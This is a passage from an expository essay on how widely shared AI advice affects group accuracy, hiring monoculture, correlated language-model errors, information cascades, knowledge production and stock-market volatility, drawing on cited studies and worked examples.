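Suppose 1,001 people vote on which of two flood defences would work better, and each of them, judging alone, has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If everyone instead follows an adviser that is right 80% of the time, each voter's chance rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from nearly 100% to 80%. A committee of 11 such voters would gain from the same adviser, because without it their majority would be right only about 75% of the time.

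An AI adviser can decide a vote even if most people ignore it. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, model voters who first form their own opinion and then, with probability s, copy an AI system's choice instead. In a large group, s is also the share of voters who copy. If 60% of voters would be right on their own and the AI is wrong, the right option gets votes from only 60% of the 1 − s who did not copy, which is a majority of all votes only if s is below one in six. More generally, when the AI is wrong, the right option wins only if (1 − s)d is greater than s, where d is its lead among unadvised voters (here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). On a harder question, where 52% of people would be right on their own, the wrong option wins once about 4% of voters copy the AI.

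Below that threshold, the votes are correlated but the majority of a large group is still right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem that covers both cases. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that the shared influence pushes each member's chance of being right below one half. If 10% of the flood-defence voters copy the AI, a wrong answer from it lowers each voter's chance only from 60% to 54%, so the majority will still be right if there are enough voters. Whether a majority is safe therefore depends on how large the right answer's lead was without the advice, as well as on the correlation between voters.

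### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

In these examples somebody adds up the judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared adviser can also do harm when everyone acts alone. Monoculture is their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Their model of hiring has these premises:

- Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and a candidate is worth the same to either firm.
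- Neither firm knows what the candidates are worth, so each relies on a ranking that contains mistakes.
- A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, independently of the other firm, or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but both firms get the same ranking from it.
- The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest candidate still available on the ranking it uses.

Take three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0. To describe the mistakes, Kleinberg and Raghavan often use the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it has in the wrong order. Suppose each such pair makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely when staff produce it and 0.46 times as likely when the algorithm does. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. These are the average values of one firm's hire:

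| This firm uses | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 62.07 | 61.44 |
| The algorithm | 63.83 | 61.79 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But as in the hockey league, both are worse off when both make that choice. Each gets 61.79, compared with the 62.07 each would get if both relied on their staff.

When two firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked candidates separately, it would often get its own first choice, who might be an excellent candidate the algorithm had ranked last. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, compared with 11.6% when both rely on their staff. Firms still adopt the algorithm because a firm that picks more accurately gains partly by leaving worse candidates for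 its rival.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model, however accurate the staff are, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap. But in the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep using its own staff, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing it.

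The losses in the paper's cases are small too. With three firms, four candidates and qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and would get 0.552 with its own staff. The loss is about 4% in a case with two firms and three candidates, but the average candidate there is worth exactly their wages, so the total is small and any percentage loss looks larger.

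The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under another standard model, named after Plackett and Luce, a firm does no worse by sharing a ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

### Replies to the hiring model

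Raghavan himself has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first dispute the model's premise that the firms' own staff make independent mistakes. Hiring managers everywhere tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so the variety that firms give up by sharing an algorithm is worth less than the model assumes.

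In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, all firms have to use the same ranking, and the loss compared with independent rankings can be large. Hedden and Raghavan also object that real firms can choose. If everyone else relies on one algorithm, a firm that looks at different information can find the good candidates the algorithm misses. This limits how bad a shared algorithm can be before a firm abandons it, but it doesn't remove the trap, because both firms in the original model adopt the algorithm by choice.

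In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on how much firms can lose when they choose their advice freely. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) In any equilibrium, the hires are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. This bound holds for any number of firms and advisers, and is the same kind of limit as the one for road networks in the previous section.

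The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement by dividing the candidates hired in the best arrangement into two groups. In the equilibrium, earlier firms have already taken the first group, so the value of those candidates counts towards the equilibrium total. Candidates in the second group are still free when the firm that would have hired them chooses. That firm could have switched to the advice it uses in the best arrangement and, on average, got at least the value of its free candidate. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms together must already be getting at least the value of the second group. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best total, so the equilibrium total is at least half of the best total.

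The bound rests on the assumptions that each candidate is worth the same to every firm, that no candidate is worth less than zero, and that each adviser is what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastically consistent. This means that for any two candidates, the adviser is at least as likely to rank the better one above the other as below it, whatever the rest of the ranking looks like.

A loss of nearly half is possible even then. Suppose many firms choose between two shared advisers, and only two candidates in a huge pool are good. One adviser always finds the best candidate and ranks the rest at random. The other puts both good candidates somewhere near the top. If every firm uses the first adviser, together they hire only one of the two good candidates. No firm switches to the second adviser, because its chance of hiring the second-best candidate would then be about as small as its current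 chance of hiring the best.

Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring. It rules out a collapse, but a guarantee of one half is weak, and the evidence that losses are usually small comes from worked cases like those above. The assumptions also exclude some worrying situations. If a bad hire can cost more than they bring in, sharing an algorithm can turn a total gain into a total loss, according to the 2021 paper. An algorithm biased against a group of people is not consistent, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the bias grows. If the wrong order is up to a quarter more likely than the right one, firms can be sure of only 39% of the best total. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

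Hedden and Raghavan's remaining argument is that variety is useful but doesn't require separate algorithms. A single system could average every firm's evaluation of a candidate and give all the firms the result. The firms would then share any remaining error, but it would be small. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms using this combined system hired the best people, closely followed by firms with separate rankings, while firms sharing an ordinary algorithm did worst. In the inflation example, the equivalent would be a chatbot whose error was no larger than the error in the average of the 1,000 independent people's estimates.

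Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such a system, since it would have to repeat the work of every firm it replaced. For example, one firm may use a personality test and another may look at social media, but a central designer may find neither worth the cost. They also think a shared algorithm may discourage firms from trying unfamiliar candidates, which relates to the loss of evidence discussed in the next section.

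### How often language models make the same mistakes

These arguments don't establish how correlated the errors of real AI models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

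Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models tended to share their errors even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 paper, uses a stricter one. For each pair of models, it estimates from the other models' answers how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. This baseline is better for telling whether two particular models are unusually alike. For a crowd that follows their advice, however, a mistake that every model is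 prone to does as much harm as one that two models learned from the same data.

An October 2026 test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

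Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. On two further sets of questions, the nine were worth 2.4 and 2.5. The corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three sets.

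Kohli deliberately included many sentences that the annotators disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the models preferred and most people did not. The Colombian test and the leaderboards don't have this problem because their questions have fixed correct answers.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events that had already been decided on the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors was 0.77, but this figure is inflated because Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Even two forecasters who gave unrelated answers close to 50% would have highly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

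Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Metaculus forecasts moved towards the answers the models would later give. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters who do much better than these models, so the test provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot because they have no view of their own.

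### Open-ended answers

Most requests for advice don't come with a list of options to choose from. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a test of more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages that matched word for word.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this shows. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and two answers about time will look similar next to an answer about cooking. For a stricter comparison, the reply used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, so they were still unusually similar,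 but much less so than the first comparison suggested. The reply also reports that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied, and it leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

Similar answers are enough to cause crowding, but they make a group less accurate only if they are also wrong in the same way. Neither study measured whether the answers shared errors.

### Whether using several models restores independence

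In the inflation example, suppose people divide evenly among five equally good chatbots instead of sharing one. If the chatbots' errors were independent, the variance of the average would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39 between them, it would fall only to about 0.10, and adding more chatbots could not bring it below about 0.08. These figures are only a rough guide, because a correlation measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The variance of 0.10 with five chatbots is far above the 0.001 for fully independent people, but it is about the same as the variance of the average without advice if people's own errors had a correlation of 0.1.

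If everyone instead asked all five chatbots and averaged the answers, the group would be no more accurate than if people had split up among the chatbots. Each person would be more accurate, though, with an error variance of about 0.15 instead of 0.25.

Kohli's results also suggest that a panel helps people who don't know which model to trust. On the first set of questions, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time. The best single model reached 71.8% on that set and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. Someone who knows which model is best for a task may therefore lose accuracy by polling the others.

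Accuracy can matter more than variety in hiring as well. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models ranked real résumés, and compared the hires with human ratings. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

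In another simulation, every firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. Even with 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. This need not raise unemployment because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, and sharing an algorithm only changes who they are.

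Asking a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

People also have to interpret several answers at once. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 participants make predictions about people from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants who saw advice from three AI advisers were more accurate than those who saw one, but five advisers were no better than three. When the advisers agreed, participants relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. The advisers were simple decision trees, chosen to be equally accurate but to differ in individual cases. Language models that share more of their errors would agree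 more often when they are wrong. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 1 in 10,000 unanimous answers would have been wrong.

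## When people stop gathering their own evidence

A shared mistake lasts until somebody checks the facts and tells the others. A programmer who tracks down an unfamiliar bug and posts the fix on a public forum helps everyone who meets the same bug later. The post also helps later chatbots, because developers train them on such posts. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the fix may stay in one private conversation. The lost benefit to others is an externality, since the programmer gains almost nothing from informing strangers. Asking the chatbot can therefore be the right choice for each person, even though it leaves the group, and eventually the chatbots, with less to learn from.

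### Information cascades

Evidence can also go to waste when people watch each other, even without an adviser. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of financial analysts who decide in turn whether to recommend a stock. The stock is equally likely to be good or bad, and each analyst's own research is right 70% of the time. Analysts see the earlier recommendations but not the research behind them.

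- The first analyst's research is favourable, so she recommends buying. The others infer what she found and put the chance that the stock is good at 70%.
- The second analyst's research is also favourable, and he recommends buying too. The chance is now 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%.
- The third analyst's research is unfavourable. It cancels one of the two favourable findings, which still leaves a 70% chance that the stock is good, so she recommends buying anyway.
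- The fourth analyst learns nothing from the third, who would have recommended buying whatever she had found. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the third analyst had followed her own research, she would probably have been wrong, but everyone after her would have learned what she found.

Suppose analysts follow their own research when their evidence is evenly balanced, as in the model in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026). A cascade starts once one recommendation leads the other by two. It settles on the wrong recommendation 15.5% of the time, and on average only about 3.4 analysts' findings influence anyone. If a thousand analysts published their findings instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

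Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. In *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), people can pay to verify a claim and publish the proof. This ends some wrong cascades, depending on whether someone who sees what the crowd chose still finds checking worth the price. Imitation can help people who find evidence hard to weigh. In an experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants who could see everyone's evidence did better when they also saw everyone's choices, even though the choices added no evidence.

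### Many people repeating one forecast

An AI adviser can start a cascade with the first person. In the model in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), people judge in turn whether a news story is true, and all of them see the same AI verdict. If the AI is more accurate than a person's own judgement, everyone repeats its verdict. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own and the AI is right 75% of the time. With the AI, everyone is right 75% of the time, which is an improvement for the first two people but makes everyone after them less accurate. Without it, the first two would be right 70% of the time, the third 78%, and later ones close to 84.5%.

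In Wang's model, only some people consult the AI, and nobody can tell who did. Suppose half the analysts use the same AI forecast instead of doing research, and the forecast, like each analyst's own research, is right 70% of the time. One time in four, the first two analysts have both used the forecast and are certain to agree. This raises the overall chance that they agree from 58% to 68.5%, so herds form sooner. But their agreement is weaker evidence because it may be one forecast repeated, and the chance that they are right when they agree falls from 84.5% to 79%. If two analysts agree with each other but not with a newcomer whose own research is right 80% of the time, she should follow them if she knows they worked independently, but trust her own research if they may have used the AI.

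The AI's accuracy and the number of people who use it determine which of these effects is stronger. Wang finds that wrong cascades become more common if the AI is less accurate than people's own research and more than half of them use it. With few users, wrong cascades can become rarer, because the doubt about repeated forecasts keeps others relying on their own research for longer.

A more accurate AI's forecast eventually becomes known, because its users will go against the crowd when the forecast contradicts it. If people's own research is right 70% of the time, everyone then follows the forecast once the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, and the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI. Just below that threshold, people without the AI still use their own findings after they learn the forecast, and the crowd is right more often than the AI. When 10% of people use the AI, crossing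 the threshold therefore raises the chance of a wrong cascade by 3.8 percentage points. The AI has to become 3.8 points more accurate to make up for this.

These results assume that everyone knows what share of people use the AI and how accurate it is. Real observers know neither, since chatbot use is hidden. If they underestimate how many people asked the AI, they will trust the herd too much.

### The Acemoglu model

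In a cascade, people have evidence that others can't see. They may also stop collecting evidence. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines this problem with a model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

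People gain general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation through the same effort. Someone who reads up on her own illness also learns some medicine, and a little of that reaches the community. The result depends on this spillover. She decides how hard to study by how much it helps her own decision, because her contribution to the community's knowledge is too small to affect her. General knowledge also becomes outdated as the world changes, so each generation has to replace some of it.

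The AI gives advice about individual cases. As this advice becomes more accurate, people gain less from studying, so they study less. They are still better off, but the next generation inherits less general knowledge, which makes studying less worthwhile for that generation too.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Then

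X(next generation) = 1 / [1/(X + kE) + d] and Y = y + me + τ.

Here e is one person's effort and E is everyone's, k and m measure how much people learn from effort, d is how much the world changes, y is what a person knows without effort, and τ is the AI's precision. Because τ appears only in the second equation, the AI affects general knowledge only by changing effort. G is the probability that an error is smaller than 1. In the simplest version, a person's payoff is G(X)G(Y) minus eᵅ/α for their effort.

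The table gives the long-run outcome for one set of invented values (d = 0.25, y = 1, m = 1, kE = 10e and α = 2).

| AI's typical error | Effort (no AI = 100) | General knowledge right | Own case right | Both right | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 83% | 72% | 60% | 0.585 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 76% | 85% | 65% | 0.646 |
| 0.58 | 9 | 61% | 95% | 58% | 0.579 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 45% | 99% | 45% | 0.448 |

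The least accurate of these AIs leaves people permanently better off, while the most accurate one leaves them much worse off. The harm wouldn't be visible at first, because the first generation to use it still has the old stock of general knowledge and gets both parts right 82% of the time. That figure falls towards 45% as the knowledge goes out of date.

General knowledge can fall to zero if effort reacts strongly enough to its reward. The elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort changes when the reward changes by 1%. It is 1 in the table, and collapse becomes possible above 4. When X is small, each generation loses an amount of general knowledge proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, this power is above 2, so as X falls, effort shrinks faster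 than the loss it has to replace. A community that starts with enough general knowledge can still keep it, but only if the AI's accuracy stays below a critical level.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of personal advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, they would first withhold the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. In the example, replacing the most accurate AI with the least accurate one raises the long-run success rate from 45% to 65%, but lowers the first generation's from 82% to 71%. They measure welfare as a long-run average, which gives no weight to this early loss. They also find that sharing what people learn more effectively always helps, and doing so doesn't require making anyone's advice worse.

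### How well the assumptions hold

The threshold of 4 is high, because at that elasticity halving the reward for learning cuts effort to a sixteenth. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical review of the model, calls for research to measure the elasticity, so collapse remains a theoretical possibility. The slower decline in the table does not require people to respond so strongly.

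In the basic model, the AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Real systems can help people find and combine what others have learned, and they can discover new things in mathematics or games, where a computer can check the answer. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to cover both abilities. If the AI also pools people's knowledge, very accurate advice still destroys general knowledge unless the pooling improves fast enough to offset the effort people stop making. If the AI makes its own discoveries, general knowledge can't fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

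The model also assumes that nobody gets credit for adding to shared knowledge. Scientists, teachers and technical writers earn a living partly by doing so, and their incentive need not disappear when a patient stops reading about an illness. The model's predictions depend on d, the rate at which knowledge becomes outdated. If d is zero, general knowledge never declines, so the model is more worrying for software or investment, where knowledge dates quickly, than for arithmetic.

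### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers found a related problem in 1988. In his model, the best way to behave changes from time to time. People can find out for themselves what works, which takes effort and carries some risk of failure, or they can copy someone with less effort. Copying works well while most people are learning for themselves. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves.

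The learners' payoff, V0, stays constant whatever the share of copiers, s, because learners don't depend on anyone else. Copying spreads until the copiers' payoff, V1(s), equals V0. The population's average payoff, W(s), then also equals V0, the same as if nobody could copy. The two-road town has the same result if nobody knows the back road at first.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) repeated the simulation with an AI that learns from the whole population at every step. On average, about 58% of the simulated people knew the best behaviour, whether everyone learned alone or could copy the AI. Making it easier or more reliable to copy the AI than to copy people didn't change that figure. A better AI attracts more users, which leaves fewer people to discover anything new.

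The average rose when people checked the AI's answer and, if it was wrong, investigated for themselves. They then got most of the saving from copying and still supplied new evidence when needed. The average also rose when the AI could learn successfully from its own experiments. It fell when the AI updated too rarely in a fast-changing world. Checking the AI's answers helped less when each use of the AI made people worse at learning alone, but people who could also copy each other mostly avoided this loss.

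An AI may also learn from text written by earlier AI systems, which can make its answers less accurate and less varied. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) use a model to show how this becomes a social dilemma. Each person gains by using the AI, but widespread use can degrade it and leave everyone worse off.

### Displaced search

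Good advice makes people less inclined to check for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that this can worsen a decision even when the advice is perfectly accurate. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% of patients who are severe cases, 1 for the 30% who are low-risk cases, and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it harms.

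Without AI, the doctor orders tests. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient and the tests cost her 0.244, which leaves 0.120. An AI then identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients, which is worth an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 across all patients. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the others, and finding the third who would benefit is no longer worth the cost of testing, so she orders no tests and treats none of them. The doctor is better off, with 0.300 instead of 0.120, but her decisions are 17.6% worse for patients. Some of the low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment were found by the tests and now go untreated.

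Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy. With more than two, it can happen but doesn't have to. Whenever some piece of advice is harmful in this way, making advice steadily more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them. A perfect adviser would do no harm, since people would have nothing left to look for. The losses may also be small. In their other medical example, with four categories of patient, decisions get only 0.6% worse.

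A doctor who stops testing also leaves no results for colleagues to learn from. Chen and colleagues don't model this loss, but the Acemoglu model centres on it.

### Question-and-answer sites since chatbots arrived

The clearest sign of a shrinking public record comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) uses counts from the site's own database and puts the number of questions below 1,000 a month.

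| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Chatbots can't explain the whole decline, because the number had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blame hostile moderators, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. But the number fell far more steeply after 2022 than before.

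Many of the questions that disappeared may have been repetitive, and losing another beginner's question about loops does the public little harm. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT and made up about 7% three years after its launch, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The drop in basic questions was concentrated in topics where the site already had plenty of material.

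However, those figures are shares of a much smaller total. If they held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, a smaller percentage drop than for easy questions.

The causes are hard to separate on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site for developers working with the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.4 hours to 12.8. But the most experienced users' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026).

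Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), however, found no decline in requests for factual advice on Reddit, a general discussion site. Their paper, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Even in 2024 and 2025, AI-written posts were too few to hide the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

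Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of community were already drifting apart, by amounts as large as the effects in earlier studies. This casts doubt on those estimates, which include a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow soon after the launch. Drift is a much less plausible explanation for a fall of 99% in under four years. The main Reddit estimate also comes from the winter and spring of 2022–23, when far fewer people used chatbots. Ibrahim and Zaki's second comparison runs to 2025 but is harder to interpret, because in 2024 Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began to show AI answers in its search results.

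None of these studies measures what people know. Some of the missing knowledge may still be in documentation and code, though KIberblick calls it an open question whether AI models can learn enough from those sources. Some is also in chatbot conversation logs, which the company that runs the chatbot may be able to use for training but other programmers can't look up.

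## Investors who consult the same models

A share price reflects what investors have found out about a company. Someone who discovers that a company is worth more than its price has a reason to buy, and the purchase pushes up the price that everyone else sees. Many investors now ask a chatbot before they trade. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors (people who invest their own money) and found that nearly half already used generative AI. The brokerage Public found that almost half of the conversations with its AI research assistant were followed by a trade within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025), though some of those customers had probably planned to trade anyway.

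AI advice is often good for an individual investor. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice, then simulated their finances over their lifetimes if they followed GPT-5.2's answers. More of them would own diversified share funds. They would also hold fewer shares as they grew older and keep more savings in reserve, as economic theory recommends. *The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 374 participants that people with access to a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it.

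*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) summarises a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of real investors' portfolios during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, the investments in people's portfolios moved more closely together and the portfolios fluctuated more, but their risk-adjusted returns were no better or worse. ChatGPT had apparently helped people spread their risk, but not beat the market.

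### If everyone buys the index fund

Everyone can follow the advice to spread their savings across many companies without reducing the benefit to anyone else. Suppose Anna has all her savings in one company and Ben has all his in another. Each company's yearly return typically differs from its average by 30 percentage points, and the two returns are unrelated. If Anna and Ben swap half their shares, that typical difference falls to 21 points for each of them, and neither gives up any expected return. An index fund, which holds every company in proportion to its market value, extends this swap to the whole market.

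Investors cannot all beat the market by following the same share tip. Together they own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return, and anyone who beats it does so at someone else's expense. If they all buy the shares a tip recommends, they only raise the price they all pay.

Advice to put more money into shares lies in between. Say a share in the whole market costs £100 and pays £5 a year, a yield of 5%. If millions of new savers push its price to £125, the yield falls to 4%. Later buyers still gain from owning shares, but less than the first new savers did, and people who already owned shares can sell at a profit.

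Index funds also do nothing to correct prices. If a company makes up 6% of the market, a fund that tracks the market puts £60 of every £1,000 into its shares, whether they are underpriced or overpriced. Other investors have to compare the price with what the company is worth. When few do, prices drift further from true values, the comparison becomes more profitable and some investors return to it. In equilibrium, their extra profit just covers the cost of the research, much as learners and copiers end up with equal payoffs in Rogers' model. Chatbots also lower that cost, since they can summarise a long annual report in seconds. They could make prices less accurate by sending savers into index funds, or more accurate by helping the remaining stock-pickers.

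### Twenty-one outages

A national stock exchange normally gives researchers only one observation of how shared advice affects a market. Outages give them more, because each one suddenly lowers the share of investors using the AI across the whole market. Xiaoxue He, an economist at Lancaster University, studied 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The overlaps lasted from 16 to 390 minutes, with an average of about 101.

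The study divides each outage into five-minute intervals and compares each interval with the same time of day for the same shares on the previous five trading days. The final sample has 1.56 million observations on 2,340 companies. Retail trades are identifiable because brokers often execute them away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price.

| Measure | Change during outages |
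|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Volatility (how much prices fluctuate) | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |
| Price impact of a trade | −15% |
| Effective gap between buying and selling prices | −4.4% |

Shares also moved together less during outages, when a single common factor accounted for 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17.0% on the comparison days. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes retail investors' beliefs more alike. As in the variance formula, mistakes that investors share don't cancel out. They move many share prices at once, so an investor can't avoid their effects by owning shares in many companies.

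The last two rows of the table concern liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Retail investors tend to buy after a price has fallen and sell after it has risen, so they take the other side of other people's trades. They did this much more during ChatGPT outages. When ChatGPT was available, they may have been following the same news as everyone else. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study with the compatible finding that retail traders have behaved more like large institutions around companies' earnings calls since ChatGPT's release. This may help the individual trader, but it leaves fewer people willing to take the opposite side of a trade.

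### How much the outages can show

A 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large next to a 5.6% fall in retail trading. One possible reason is that fund managers, analysts and journalists lost ChatGPT at the same time, so some of the effect may not come from retail investors. The result could also be due to chance, because all shares experience the same market-wide movements, which makes the useful sample for this estimate closer to 21 outages than to 1.56 million observations.

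The comparison days for the outage of March 20, 2023 came from the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when American markets were in such turmoil that almost any other day would look calm. Xiaoxue He found that the fall in trading persisted after excluding outages that coincided with scheduled economic announcements, but this check still included the March 20 comparison.

The evidence of herding is also mixed. If ChatGPT pushed retail investors in the same direction, their orders should have been more one-sided when it was working. The imbalance between their buying and selling fluctuated less from one interval to the next, but its size did not clearly differ.

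Xiaoxue He acknowledges further limits. The data contain no ChatGPT conversations or individual accounts, so the study can't link any person's trade to an answer. The sample covers only shares that retail investors trade often. Some people probably switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the estimates too low. An outage affects only people who would have asked during those minutes, so the estimates don't cover savers who took a chatbot's advice last year and have held an index fund ever since.

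### Noise or information

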